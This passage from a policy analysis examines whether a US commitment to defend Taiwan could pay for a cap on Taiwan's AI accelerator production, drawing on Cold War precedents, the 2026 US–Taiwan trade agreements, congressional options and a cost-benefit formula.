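The Carnegie Endowment (2007) called these high-level approaches an "incomplete success," and later events support that judgment. In the 1980s, Taiwan again began secretly building the capability to separate plutonium, according to *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (Institute for Science and International Security). This time the United States had a senior informant, Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel and the deputy director of the nuclear research institute. He became a CIA informant in 1984 and for four years met a case officer every few months at safe houses around Taipei. He confirmed intelligence, described new projects and photographed documents. In January 1988, the CIA moved him and his family to the United States.

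Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and the Reagan administration confronted his successor, Lee Teng-hui. David Albright, who wrote a book about the program, told Cheung that Chang had given Washington evidence that Taiwan "couldn't deny." American specialists dismantled the plutonium plant and oversaw the removal of heavy water and used fuel. Burr reports that the Taiwanese had not yet separated any plutonium at the plant. Taiwan also shut down the reactor, and Lee had to sign another promise to give up weapons research.

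Washington mostly coerced Taipei. As early as 1973, Americans warned that suspicious work would endanger nuclear cooperation, which mattered a great deal to Taiwan because it was building nuclear power plants. A 1978 American law made the threat more formal by letting the government suspend nuclear exports to a country that broke its agreements. Albright thinks Washington could also have reduced its security commitment or military aid if Taiwan had succeeded. Taiwan received some rewards, but they mostly preserved what it already had. It kept its access to American reactors and fuel, and the ambassador wanted "every consideration" for a visiting Taiwanese official to strengthen the moderates in Taiwan.

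Chiang gave his assurance in September 1978. Washington offered no new security promise, and in December President Carter announced that he would recognize Beijing and end the existing defense treaty. In January 1979, at a defense symposium in Taiwan, a senior official argued for nuclear weapons, saying "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer." Others there strongly disagreed, and an inspection that May went smoothly. But the American embassy had warned in 1977 that Taiwan's fears about its security would keep giving some officials an argument for the bomb. A believable defense pledge would have weakened that argument.

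A pledge would suit a chip cap less well, because Taiwan makes AI chips mainly to earn money. The pledge could replace some of the protection that people believe the silicon shield provides, but it would not compensate TSMC's shareholders for lost sales. People in Taipei who remember 1978 might also ask why the government should give up another technology before getting the American promise in writing.

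### The January 2026 trade deal

On January 15, 2026, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and its counterpart, the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO), signed a memorandum on trade and investment. It is the most recent deal in which Taiwan made concessions over its chip industry. The two governments did not release the full text at the time, as Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade & Investment* (2026) noted, but the Commerce Department's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment* set out the main terms:

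- Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American production of semiconductors, energy and AI.
- Taiwan would provide another $250 billion in credit guarantees, which make it easier for smaller suppliers to borrow and follow the big companies abroad.
- The United States would charge no more than 15 percent under its "reciprocal" tariffs, the country-by-country rates that President Trump introduced in 2025. The same ceiling would apply to Section 232 tariffs, which cover particular industries on national security grounds.
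- A Taiwanese company building a chip plant in the United States could import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of Section 232 duties during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity once it was finished.

Under the last term, a company building a plant for 100,000 wafers a year could bring in 250,000 wafers' worth of chips duty-free, and then 150,000 a year after the plant opened. This allowance rewards TSMC for building more factories in Arizona, but a cap on chip output would limit what it could make in them. If Washington wanted both, the two governments would have to rewrite the trade deal or give Arizona part of Taiwan's production quota.

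NTD's *US, Taiwan Reach $500 Billion Chips Deal* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had a much larger goal of bringing 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and that he expected TSMC to double its presence there. Neither figure was among the agreed terms. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led the negotiations for Taiwan, said in February that moving 40 percent was impossible. A defense pledge traded for a cap on chip output would face the same problem if an American official announced a lower cap than Taipei had accepted, or a Taiwanese official announced a broader pledge than Washington had given.

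Neither the January memorandum nor the fuller Agreement on Reciprocal Trade of February 12 contained a promise to defend Taiwan. In the preamble of the February agreement, AIT and TECRO said they intended to increase "bilateral alignment on economic and security matters," which in practice concerned trade policy. Yee (2026), in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*, asked what "alignment" requires in the provisions on the two governments' export controls. The answer could matter for a cap. Taiwan has accepted in principle that American security concerns should influence where its chips go, and a cap would extend this to how many it makes. The agreement also shows that the two unofficial offices can handle complicated commitments on chips without anyone recognizing Taiwan as a state.

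In return, Taiwan mainly got relief from tariffs that Washington itself had threatened or imposed. The American rate started at 32 percent, fell to 20 percent on top of ordinary duties, and then to 15 percent with ordinary duties included, according to 東森美洲電視's *美對台301關稅待定案！* (2026). American negotiators wanted to lower the tariffs only after Taiwan's legislature had approved the agreement, Cheng told reporters, but they eventually agreed to lower them beforehand, Taiwan News reported. In a chip deal, Taiwan would have good reason to ask that the pledge take effect before its legislature voted on the cap.

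Later in February, the Supreme Court disrupted the American side of the deal by striking down the legal basis for the reciprocal tariffs, so the administration had to rebuild them under other laws. It opened two investigations under Section 301, which lets the president respond to unfair trade practices. The first, on goods made with forced labor, led to a 10 percent tariff on Taiwan in July. The second, on excess industrial capacity, led to a proposal on November 25 for the 15 percent rate that the two governments had agreed on. According to 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026), the investigation's report also listed a 25 percent rate for Taiwan in case Washington was dissatisfied with later consultations and commitments. A public hearing begins on January 25, 2027, before the final decision.

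For now, Taiwan's traditional industrial and farm exports face a 10 percent tariff, which is less than Taiwan agreed to pay. But more than 70 percent of its exports to the United States are semiconductors, electronics and related goods, and Washington had not announced its main semiconductor tariffs by late November. The duty-free allowances have no practical value until it does. In June, Cheng's officials were still negotiating the allowances and a list of exemptions. 中央社's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026) reported Cheng as saying that the later the tariffs came the better, until Taiwan had settled its preferential treatment.

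Taiwan's legislature has not voted on the deal. The Cabinet confirmed in January that the deal needed legislative approval (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal requires legislative approval*, 2026), and review could have begun on March 12 (Taipei Times, 2026). After the court ruling, the Cabinet held the agreement back. On November 26, Cheng said the agreement would go to the legislature with the memorandum once the United States had finished its tariff investigation (Newtalk). Taiwan's tariff cuts, including the one on American cars, must wait until then.

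The parties already disagree about the deal. 應 (2026) reported in *在野籲謹慎應對美301調查報告* that the ruling DPP was optimistic about the new investigation because of the signed agreements, while the KMT and the Taiwan People's Party told the government to be careful and prepare a response. If the legislature rejected the deal, Washington could retaliate. Scholars quoted in the Liberty Times in June warned that Section 301 tariffs have no upper limit.

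Governments can easily check whether a company has built a factory, but it is harder to tell whether a deal caused it to build. TSMC's commitments in Arizona now total $265 billion, more than the whole investment target, but it had announced $165 billion of that by March 2025. The import allowance is better designed in this respect because it depends on a plant's capacity. A company that builds less gets less, and neither government has to accuse the other of bad faith. A defense pledge would be hard to reduce in proportion to how far TSMC exceeded its quota.

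### How a chip cap compares

The table compares the three earlier concessions with a freeze on AI accelerator output. The cost of the freeze is the 2027 estimate, measured against the sales TSMC could otherwise expect.

| Taiwanese concession | Cost to Taiwan | How quickly Taiwan could reverse it | How easily others could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on using force, 1954 | Little money, but a central aim of Chiang's government | Within hours | Easy for an invasion, harder for small raids |
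| End of nuclear weapons work | A possible deterrent and some control over its own research | Years, once the fuel and equipment were gone | Hard, even with inspectors, until an insider helped |
| Investment in the United States, 2026 | At least $250 billion of private money, which should earn some return | Slowly, once the plants existed | Easy to count plants, harder to tell which are new |
| Freeze on AI chip output | 1.6–3.1% of GDP, rising each year | Years, to build the capacity it had forgone | Factories are few and large, but inspectors need secret production data |

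A freeze would be the first of these concessions to directly limit Taiwan's main source of growth, and its effect would grow over time. The 1954 notes cost the economy almost nothing, and the investment deal at least gives the companies factories they can profit from. Ending the nuclear program denied Taiwan a weapon that might have protected it, though Albright argues that the weapon would have made a Chinese attack more likely.

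A chip cap should be easier to verify than the nuclear program was. Taiwan could hide a small plutonium plant inside a research institute, and each weapon needed only a few kilograms. A worthwhile breach of a chip cap would involve many thousands of chips, which would need memory, packaging, buyers and electricity. Still, American teams visited Taiwan's nuclear sites repeatedly and could not be sure what was happening there. Inspectors of a chip cap would want legal protection for engineers who reported violations, so that they would not have to leave the country as Chang did.

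Taipei would worry more that the US could reverse its pledge faster than Taiwan could recover from a freeze. A five-year freeze would leave Taiwan without the factories, trained engineers and suppliers it would otherwise have added. Catching up could be slow, since C.C. Wei estimates that a new process takes five to seven years to reach high-volume production. A president could weaken the pledge in a single interview. The American side changed quickly in both of the later bargains. Carter announced the end of the treaty three months after Chiang's promise on nuclear weapons, and the Supreme Court disrupted the tariff deal within weeks of its signing.

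Taiwan's leaders also have less freedom to make such bargains than they once did. Burr points out that authoritarian rule let them settle nuclear questions without regard to public opinion, and Chiang Kai-shek had the same freedom in 1954. President Lai does not control the legislature. His government has not yet sent the legislature a trade deal that lowered tariffs on Taiwan's exports, and a limit on the island's most profitable industry would be much harder to pass.

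## Who in Washington could give the pledge, and in what form

How quickly Washington could take back a pledge depends mainly on who gives it. A president can promise to defend Taiwan without asking anyone, and the next president can drop the promise just as easily. Congress could make it last longer, but no law can make a president fight. The main options are:

| Form | Who must approve it | How it could end | Fit with unofficial relations |
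|---|---|---|---|
| Private assurance | The president | Silently, at any time | Good |
| Presidential statement | The president | With another statement | Good |
| Written policy or joint declaration | The president | A president withdraws it | Good, unless the two presidents sign it |
| Advance authorization of force | Both chambers of Congress and the president | On its expiry date, or by repeal | Good, if the law deals only with force |
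| Amendment to the Taiwan Relations Act | Both chambers and the president | By repeal | Very good |
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | Usually by a year's notice | Poor |

### Promises a president can make alone

A president could give a private pledge in a letter, or through the American Institute in Taiwan, as Reagan did with the Six Assurances. This would provoke Beijing least, but it would hardly deter Xi, who might never hear of it. It would also be a weak offer in return for a chip cap, because Taiwan's legislators could not weigh a promise they had not seen. A private pledge might also go unkept, as South Vietnam's did. President Nixon privately assured President Nguyen Van Thieu, who was reluctant to accept the 1973 peace agreement, that the United States would retaliate if North Vietnam broke it. Congress cut off money for combat in Indochina that summer,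 and American forces did not return when the North conquered the South in 1975.

A public statement would at least reach Beijing. A prepared speech would be harder for officials to explain away than Biden's remarks were, although it would have no more legal force. If a ten-year cap began in January 2027, Trump would be in office for only the first two years.

The president could also put the pledge in the National Security Strategy or in a directive to the Pentagon. Military planners would then have to prepare to carry it out, and the resulting stockpiles and basing agreements could remain after that president left office. Alternatively, Washington and Taipei could issue a joint declaration. If the two presidents signed it, it would look like diplomatic recognition, but the unofficial offices that represent the two governments could sign instead, as they did for the January 2026 trade memorandum.

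With any of these forms of pledge, Beijing could still hope that Congress would cut the war short. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days, or up to 90 with an extension, to end American involvement in fighting that Congress has not authorized. Presidents have disputed this limit and found ways around it, but a war over Taiwan could easily last longer than 90 days.

### Authorizing force in advance

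Congress has authorized the use of force for Taiwan in advance once, in January 1955, when it empowered President Eisenhower to protect Taiwan and the Pescadores. It repealed this authority in 1974. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, has tried several times to pass a modern version, the Taiwan Invasion Prevention Act. The bill he introduced with Representative Ted Yoho in 2020 did not reach the formal agenda before that year's election, the Taipei Times reported. The 2021 House version had eight Republican cosponsors, and ProPublica's *Taiwan Invasion Prevention Act* (2021) lists no action on it after its referral to committee. Scott then offered the text as an amendment to the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2023 and reintroduced the bill in February 2023.

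Under the latest of these bills, the U.S. Senate's *Taiwan Invasion Prevention Act* (2023), the president could use the armed forces as he judged "necessary and appropriate" to protect Taiwan against:

- a direct attack by China's military on Taiwan's military;
- the Chinese military's seizure of territory under Taiwan's "effective jurisdiction";
- danger to the lives of Taiwanese soldiers or civilians, if some had died or were in imminent danger of being killed.

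The bill would allow the president to fight but not require it. A separate clause urges the president to declare publicly that American policy is to protect Taiwan against these actions. That declaration would be the defense pledge, but the clause expresses only the "sense of Congress," so a president could ignore it.

The bill would protect more territory than the 1954 treaty did, because Taiwan's effective jurisdiction includes Kinmen and Matsu. But it does not mention blockades, and would cover one only if it put lives in imminent danger. A pledge given in return for a chip cap would need to address blockades more clearly, because Taiwan depends on imported fuel and food.

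The authorization would satisfy the War Powers Resolution, so the 60-day limit would not apply. It would expire after five years, although the bill recommends renewing it. An expiry date would be awkward in a chip deal. If the cap lasted longer than the authorization, Taipei would have to keep limiting its output while Congress debated a renewal, and Beijing would know when to press Washington to let the authorization lapse.

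Other parts of Scott's bill fit badly with unofficial relations. They call for the president or secretary of state to meet Taiwan's president in Taiwan within a year, for combined military exercises, and for the US Navy to revive its Taiwan patrol force. A bill written for a chip deal could omit them.

Congress has been much more willing to threaten China's economy than to commit to fighting for Taiwan. In 2025, the House unanimously passed the Taiwan Conflict Deterrence Act, which would impose economic penalties if China invaded (Capitol Releases, 2025). The PROTECT Taiwan Act, which also relies on financial pressure, passed the House on February 9, 2026, and went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (The Lobby News, *PROTECT Taiwan Act*, 2025). Even members who strongly support Taiwan might not vote for war.

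### Amending the Taiwan Relations Act

Congress could turn the Taiwan Relations Act into a defense pledge by adding a few words. Section 3(c) now requires the president and Congress to determine "appropriate action" if Taiwan is in danger. An amendment could add that the United States "would act to meet" an armed attack, a phrase from its treaties with Pacific allies. Passing it would take a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. An amendment would suit unofficial relations better than any other binding form, because Taipei does not have to sign an American law.

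An amendment could also last longer than a treaty, because a president cannot repeal a law alone and could veto a repeal that Congress passed. But it would not guarantee action. Trump has been able to delay arms that the Act already provides for, and no court is likely to order a president to go to war. The amendment would mainly make it politically harder to stay out, since the president would have to explain why the country was abandoning a commitment in its own law.

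Taipei might want a signed agreement. In 2023, Congress passed a law approving a trade agreement between the unofficial offices that represent the United States and Taiwan. Congress could approve a defense agreement the same way, without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. Some senators would object that the Constitution requires a treaty for a promise this serious, and the United States did use treaties for its alliances with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines. Still, an agreement approved by law is probably the strongest pledge Taiwan could get without being recognized as a state.

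### What American treaties promise

Taiwan might assume that a treaty would oblige the United States to fight. None of Washington's treaties with its Pacific allies does so.

| Treaty | Attack covered | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 1951 | On either party in the Pacific area | "act to meet the common dangers in accordance with its constitutional processes" |
| South Korea, 1953 | On territory under either party's administrative control in the Pacific area | The same, with "danger" in the singular |
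| Taiwan, 1954 (ended) | On either party's territories in the Western Pacific | The same as for South Korea |
| Japan, 1960 | On either party in territories under Japan's administration | "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional provisions and processes" |

The wording for the Philippines comes from "The World and Japan" Database (1951), and the wording for Japan from a copy of the treaty published by the CIA. Under these treaties, to "act" could mean sending ammunition or imposing sanctions, and the reference to constitutional processes preserves Congress's power to decide on war. The Lieber Institute, a center for the law of war at West Point, compared five defense arrangements in the Indo-Pacific and concluded that none obliges one partner to defend another militarily.

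This wording is close to that of the Taiwan Relations Act, under which the president and Congress must also follow "constitutional processes." A treaty would add a promise to act and a statement that an attack on Taiwan endangered the United States itself. The alliances with Japan and South Korea are more believable than their wording alone suggests, because tens of thousands of American troops are stationed there and an attacker would probably have to fight them from the start. If Taipei insisted on a promise that American forces would automatically fight, it would be asking for more than Tokyo or Seoul has.

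A pledge to Taiwan could define the territory it covers the way the US treaty with Japan does. That treaty applies to land under Japan's "administration," whoever owns it. Washington therefore says the treaty covers the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, while taking no position on their sovereignty.

The Senate can also narrow a treaty when it approves one. On January 26, 1954, it approved the treaty with South Korea "with an understanding" (U.S. Senate (1954)). The understanding limited the American obligation to external armed attacks, so South Korea could not invade the North and then call on the United States for help. Senators could use a similar understanding to exclude a war that followed a Taiwanese declaration of independence.

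A treaty would need 67 votes in a full Senate, which would be difficult to get, but the diplomatic obstacle is larger. Signing a treaty with the government in Taipei would mean treating it as a second Chinese government or as the government of a separate state, and Washington recognizes neither.

### How President Carter ended the last treaty

The old defense treaty was to remain in force "indefinitely," but Article 10 let either party end it with a year's notice, according to USC's *Mutual Defense Treaty* (1954). Carter gave that notice as part of recognizing Beijing, without asking the Senate, which had approved the treaty by a two-thirds vote.

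Senator Barry Goldwater argued in a 1977 speech, reprinted by Teaching American History, that the Constitution required the Senate or Congress to take part in ending any treaty. He and other members of Congress sued Carter. A federal district judge agreed, holding that historical practice required the Senate's participation, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Goldwater v. Carter*. The appeals court sided with Carter. On December 13, 1979, less than three weeks before the treaty ended, the Supreme Court threw out the appeals court's judgment without hearing oral argument and ordered the case dismissed.

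Six justices voted for dismissal, but no single reason won a majority. The opinions, published by FindLaw, divide as follows:

- William Rehnquist and three others thought that ending a treaty was a political question for the president and Congress, because the Constitution does not explain how to do it.
- Lewis Powell thought that the courts could decide such a question, but only after Congress had formally opposed the president. The Senate had debated a resolution requiring its approval but never held a final vote.
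- Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result without giving a reason.
- William Brennan would have ruled for Carter, because the treaty rested on the abandoned view that Taipei's government was the legitimate government of China, and presidents alone decide which governments to recognize.
- Harry Blackmun and Byron White wanted to hear full arguments first.

The Court therefore never decided whether a president may end a defense treaty alone. The treaty ended anyway, and later presidents have withdrawn from other treaties without a Senate vote. Taiwan could work for years to win the votes of two-thirds of the Senate for a new treaty, and a president could then end it by written notice.

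Congress could reduce this risk by requiring its own consent to withdrawal. In 2023, it barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress. With a similar law on Taiwan, Congress would already have taken the position that Powell found missing in 1979 if a president withdrew without its consent. Brennan's argument would also be weaker, because a new pledge would not depend on recognizing Taipei. Judges who agreed with Rehnquist might still refuse to hear a challenge to the withdrawal. Taipei could also ask for a much longer notice period, since a year would not be enough to rebuild the chip capacity it had given up.

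### The $14 billion arms package

The Trump administration's handling of its largest pending arms sale to Taiwan gives some idea of how it would treat a pledge. The package includes Patriot missiles, an automated command system and a 360-degree radar for Taiwan's T-Dome air defense network. In May, Taiwan's legislature passed a $25 billion defense spending bill that should help pay for the package, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026).

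Congressional leaders informally cleared the package in January, which some news reports describe as approval by Congress. The administration must still formally notify Congress before it can complete the sale, and the president has held the package at this stage since then. Congress can pass a resolution to block a sale after it is notified, but it cannot make a president notify it.

Officials have given different explanations for the delay. In May, they said they were checking whether the United States had enough weapons for its operations against Iran. Taiwan said at the time that nobody had told it about a delay (Blanchard and Lee, 2026, *Taiwan says it has not been told by US of arms sales*). On June 5, Trump told reporters of the sale, "We're looking at that" (Taipei Times, 2026, *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says*). In August, the Republican congressman Michael McCaul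 predicted that the president would submit the package soon (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress*). Seven weeks later, Rubio said it was still under review.

Diplomacy with China probably explains more of the delay than the shortage of weapons does. Trump and Xi expected to meet four times in 2026, and after their September summit analysts thought Washington might wait because two meetings remained (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings*, 2026). By October, a US official was saying the chances of splitting the package into smaller parts "have gone way up," eNCA reported. Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk recommended in the German Marshall Fund article that the administration start with a small part and notify Congress quickly. They warned that China sees the delay as proof that it has a say in the timing of American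 arms sales, and that a longer delay will make China angrier about the sale.

ABC News reported that the White House was still holding the package when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, and the available reports show no approval since. The fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in December, gives Trump another reason to wait.

Taiwan's government has avoided complaining in public. Its defense minister said in September that he had received no notice of a policy change and that talks on individual deals were continuing (Wu 2026, *A $14 billion U.S. arms deal to Taiwan is stalled*). Taiwan needs American goodwill too much to criticize Washington openly, so his remark is weak evidence that Taipei is satisfied.

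### Whether Taiwan could believe this administration

Trump's description of the package as "a very good negotiating chip" gives Taipei a serious reason to doubt any pledge he might make. Xi wants Washington to stop selling arms to Taiwan, but he would presumably concede even more to have it withdraw a formal promise of defense. A president who sees Taiwan's security as something to trade with Beijing could get the chip cap from Taipei and later offer Xi the pledge's withdrawal.

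Trump also said he discussed the arms sales with Xi "in great detail," which touches on the second of the Six Assurances, about consulting Beijing in advance. In June, Michael DeSombre, the State Department's top official for East Asia, told a House committee that Beijing was "constantly talking to us" about its opposition to the sales, and that this was not "in any way a deviation from the Six Assurances," Sim reported. DeSombre has a point, since American diplomats cannot stop Chinese officials from raising the sales, but holding back weapons as leverage goes further than listening to a complaint. Glaser and Munk consider Trump's position "at odds with the spirit" of the assurances, which seems fair even if he has not broken their wording.

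The president seems to treat the subject less seriously. According to the US ambassador, David Perdue, he told Xi at the September summit that the arms sale to Taiwan was routine and asked whether China would like to buy American weapons too (Finley (2026), in *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan*).

Trump's remarks on Taiwanese independence are just as hard to interpret. Washington's position is that it "does not support" independence, and Beijing wants it to "oppose" independence. In May, Trump said that he was "not looking to have somebody go independent." The KMT's chair, Cheng Li-wun, treated this as opposition to independence and welcomed it as a "relatively positive first step," according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. But Trump did not adopt Beijing's wording when Xi pressed him in September. Taiwan's representative in Washington, Alexander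 Yui, said afterward that the United States had made clear its position was unchanged, and that neither government's list of summit results mentioned Taiwan (Prokerala's *Taiwan presses Trump on $14 billion arms deal*, 2026).

Washington could exclude from the pledge a war that followed a declaration of independence, without taking a position on whether Taiwan should become independent. If it wrote that it "opposes" independence, it would give Beijing a concession that Chinese negotiators have sought for years, in a document meant to reassure Taipei.

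There are arguments for taking a pledge from Trump seriously. He has said plainly that he does not want to fight a distant war, so a formal promise from him would surprise Beijing more than the same promise from Biden. It would also put his relationship with Xi at risk, and people tend to believe promises that are risky to make. But the Foreign Policy Research Institute points out that Trump's words on Taiwan often do not lead to action, and that policy has been more stable than his remarks suggest. That makes his remarks less worrying, but it also gives Taipei a reason to discount a promise from him.

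A statement from Trump alone would probably not be enough to justify a cap that lasted beyond his term. He could make the pledge more believable by first releasing the arms package despite Xi's objections, which would show that he was willing to accept consequences, and then asking Congress to put the pledge into law. Those steps would give Taipei and Beijing better evidence than another interview.

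### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections, and the new Congress takes office in January 2027. In July, the Foreign Policy Research Institute said that Trump might face a "less acquiescent Congress" in the second half of his term, and noted that some Republicans were also resisting him on Taiwan.

Any Taiwan bill that has not become law by January, including the Six Assurances to Taiwan Act, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The new Congress could hold hearings on the arms delay or add Taiwan provisions to the annual defense bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. But it would need two-thirds of both chambers to pass a defense pledge over Trump's veto. Even then, Beijing would know that the president who had to carry out the pledge had opposed it.

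If Trump did support a pledge, Democrats might hesitate to authorize a war for a president they distrust. They could insist on conditions, such as a list of the attacks that would count or a requirement to consult Congress before using force. These conditions would slow the bill and might weaken the pledge's effect on Beijing. But a pledge that passed with many votes from both parties would have the best chance of surviving the change of president in January 2029.

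## Whether a defense pledge could pay for a chip cap

The closest thing to a published proposal for this exchange is a September 2025 remark by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who linked American protection to where Taiwan makes its chips. Some writers on AI agreements suggest offering security benefits to encourage countries to join, but they rarely mean a promise to defend those countries.

### The nearest proposals

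Lutnick told the cable network NewsNation on September 28, 2025, that Taiwan and the United States should split chip production evenly. Ars Technica's *Taiwan rejects Trump's demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US* (2025) described this as an exchange for "some kind of security guarantee." Chung's *Has Lutnick signalled the end of Taiwan's 'silicon shield' against Beijing?* described it as closer to a threat that Washington could not guarantee Taiwan's defense unless Taiwan moved much of its production.

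Lutnick's words suggest that he saw the factories as a military requirement. "If you have 95%, how am I gonna get it to protect you?" he asked, according to Liu in *Taiwan says it will resist pressure from Washington*. He meant that the United States would need chips made at home to fight a war over Taiwan. He did not say what the United States would do for Taiwan once it had those chips.

Reports differed even on the size of the demand. Liu put it at half of Taiwan's production capacity, but Bloomberg's *Taiwan Must Help US to Make Half Its Chips, Commerce Chief Says* (2025) put it at half of the chips Americans need, which is a smaller request because Taiwan also supplies the rest of the world.

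Three days later, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said that the idea had not come up in the latest round of talks and that "we will not agree to such a condition," according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Rejects US Demand for Half of Chips* (2025). Hsu Yu-chen, a KMT legislator, called it "outright plunder." Yet in January Taipei signed a trade deal that included large investments in American chipmaking, so it seems to have objected more to Lutnick's terms than to bargaining over chips. Unlike an even split, a cap could also leave Taiwan with its present share of world production.

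Plans for AI agreements mostly offer rewards other than a defense pledge. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found three incentives for joining: a shared research program, access to AI technology for countries that are behind, and trade. In the trade version, members would restrict AI trade with countries that did not meet the agreed standards. Scher and colleagues' draft mentions "security" as a benefit, but it also allows for sanctions against countries that hold out.

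Other writers use "guarantee" to mean a country's promise not to threaten others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers how devices built into AI chips could help a government prove that it was keeping such a promise, for example by showing that an AI-based weapon could be used only for defense. The purpose is to remove other countries' reasons to attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to dominate them. Such promises might reassure Beijing, but they would not oblige anyone to help Taiwan.

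### Taipei's break-even condition

The pledge is worth the cap to Taipei if

C < (d − e)D

C is the cap's yearly cost to Taiwan, and D is what Taiwan would lose in a war. The pledge lowers the yearly chance of war by d. If the cap weakens the silicon shield, it raises that chance by e.

The condition comes from comparing Taiwan's average yearly losses with and without the deal. If the yearly chance of war is now p, Taiwan loses an average of pD a year without the deal. With the deal, it loses an average of (p − d + e)D from war, plus C from the cap. Taiwan therefore loses less with the deal when C is less than (d − e)D.

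If C is $20 billion and D is $2 trillion, about two years of Taiwan's GDP, the net fall, d − e, must be more than 20 ÷ 2,000, or one percentage point a year. If the chance of war is now 3 percent a year, the deal has to bring it below 2 percent.

The table repeats the calculation with the earlier estimates of lost GDP. The last column assumes that without a cap, sales of AI accelerators would grow by another 57 percent in 2028.

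| Cap, based on 2026 output | GDP lost in 2027 | Net fall needed in 2027 | Net fall needed in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | $16–31 billion | 0.8–1.6 points | 2.0–4.0 points |
| 50% cut | $30–58 billion | 1.5–2.9 points | 2.7–5.3 points |
| Halt | $43–85 billion | 2.2–4.3 points | 3.4–6.7 points |

Taiwan loses about two and a half times as much in the second year of a freeze as in the first, because it gives up two years of growth instead of one, but the pledge does not become two and a half times as effective. Taipei might therefore accept a one-year freeze and be right to refuse a three-year one. The pledge could more easily compensate Taiwan for a cap that let output grow slowly.

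The required fall in risk could be smaller than the table suggests. If scarcity let TSMC charge 25 percent more for its accelerators, the low estimate for a freeze in 2027 would drop from 0.8 points to about 0.4. Foreign investors own most of TSMC, so some of the lost profit would be theirs rather than Taiwan's. D also leaves out deaths and the loss of self-government, which many Taiwanese would presumably consider the worst results of a defeat. If Taipei put the whole loss at $10 trillion, a cap costing $20 billion a year would require a net fall in risk of only 0.2 points.

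C also depends on how Taiwan's leaders view AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that governments willing to sign such an agreement would see AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s, and would also expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially. If Taiwan's leaders shared that fear, they would count the cap itself as a benefit, and C might be close to zero or even negative. C would be larger than the lost chip sales if they expected the growth but did not share the fear.

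### How much a pledge could lower the risk

A pledge cannot remove more risk than there is, so d depends on how likely war is now. McKinney and Harris put the chance of a major invasion within ten years near 80 percent. If every year is equally dangerous, that is about 15 percent a year, and a pledge that removed only a tenth of that risk would lower it by 1.5 percentage points. This would offset the cost of a freeze in 2027 on all but the highest estimates. If the ten-year chance is instead 10 percent, the yearly risk is only about 1 percent, and even a pledge that made war impossible would offset the cost of a freeze only if that cost were near the low end of the range.

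According to The Jerusalem Post's *US allies fear Donald Trump may trade Taiwan support*, President Trump has said Xi personally assured him China would not attack Taiwan while Trump is in office. If that assurance were reliable, a US pledge would add almost nothing before January 2029, and most of its value would depend on Trump's successors. Taipei has little reason to rely on Xi's assurance, since Beijing has never renounced the use of force.

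If the defenders of strategic ambiguity are right, d could even be negative, and Taiwan should refuse the pledge even if it were free.

The rise in risk from a weaker silicon shield, e, is probably smaller. Suppose the shield now lowers the yearly chance of war by one percentage point, and AI chips account for half of that. In the earlier example, a 50 percent cut in output reduced the world's loss if Taiwan's AI chips were cut off by a third. If the protection from AI chips fell in proportion, e would be 1 × ½ × ⅓, or about 0.17 points. It would be 0.5 points under a halt and close to zero under a freeze, as long as the world needed the chips as much as before.

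Nobody can estimate d or e to within a percentage point, and an error of that size is enough to change whether Taiwan should accept a freeze. The condition is more useful for ruling deals out. If D is $2 trillion, a halt would need to come with a net fall of at least 2.2 points in the chance of war in its first year. Anyone who puts the ten-year chance of war below 20 percent should rule out a halt, because that implies an annual chance of less than about 2.2 percent, and even eliminating it would not be enough.

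### Whether a useful pledge needs a price

If defending Taiwan serves American interests, Washington should promise to do it without asking for anything in return. Otherwise, Taipei and Beijing have little reason to believe the promise, because a concession Taiwan made years earlier would not reduce American losses in a war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* supports the first possibility, arguing that American leadership in AI depends on Taiwan's supply chain and that this gives Washington a business reason to keep the island stable.

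A defense pledge can be partly in America's interest and still not be worth giving without a chip cap in return. Suppose better deterrence is worth $30 billion a year to the United States, but the added risk of having to fight costs it $40 billion a year. Washington would not give the pledge for nothing, but it would if it valued the cap at more than $10 billion a year.

This explains why Washington might sign the pledge, but not why it would go to war to honor it. Once China had attacked, an American president would weigh the harm of a war against what the United States could still lose by staying out, including its reputation for keeping promises. The cap would affect that decision only if a Chinese conquest threatened it. A conquest might, because China would then control the chip factories and Washington would have to trust it to keep limiting their output.

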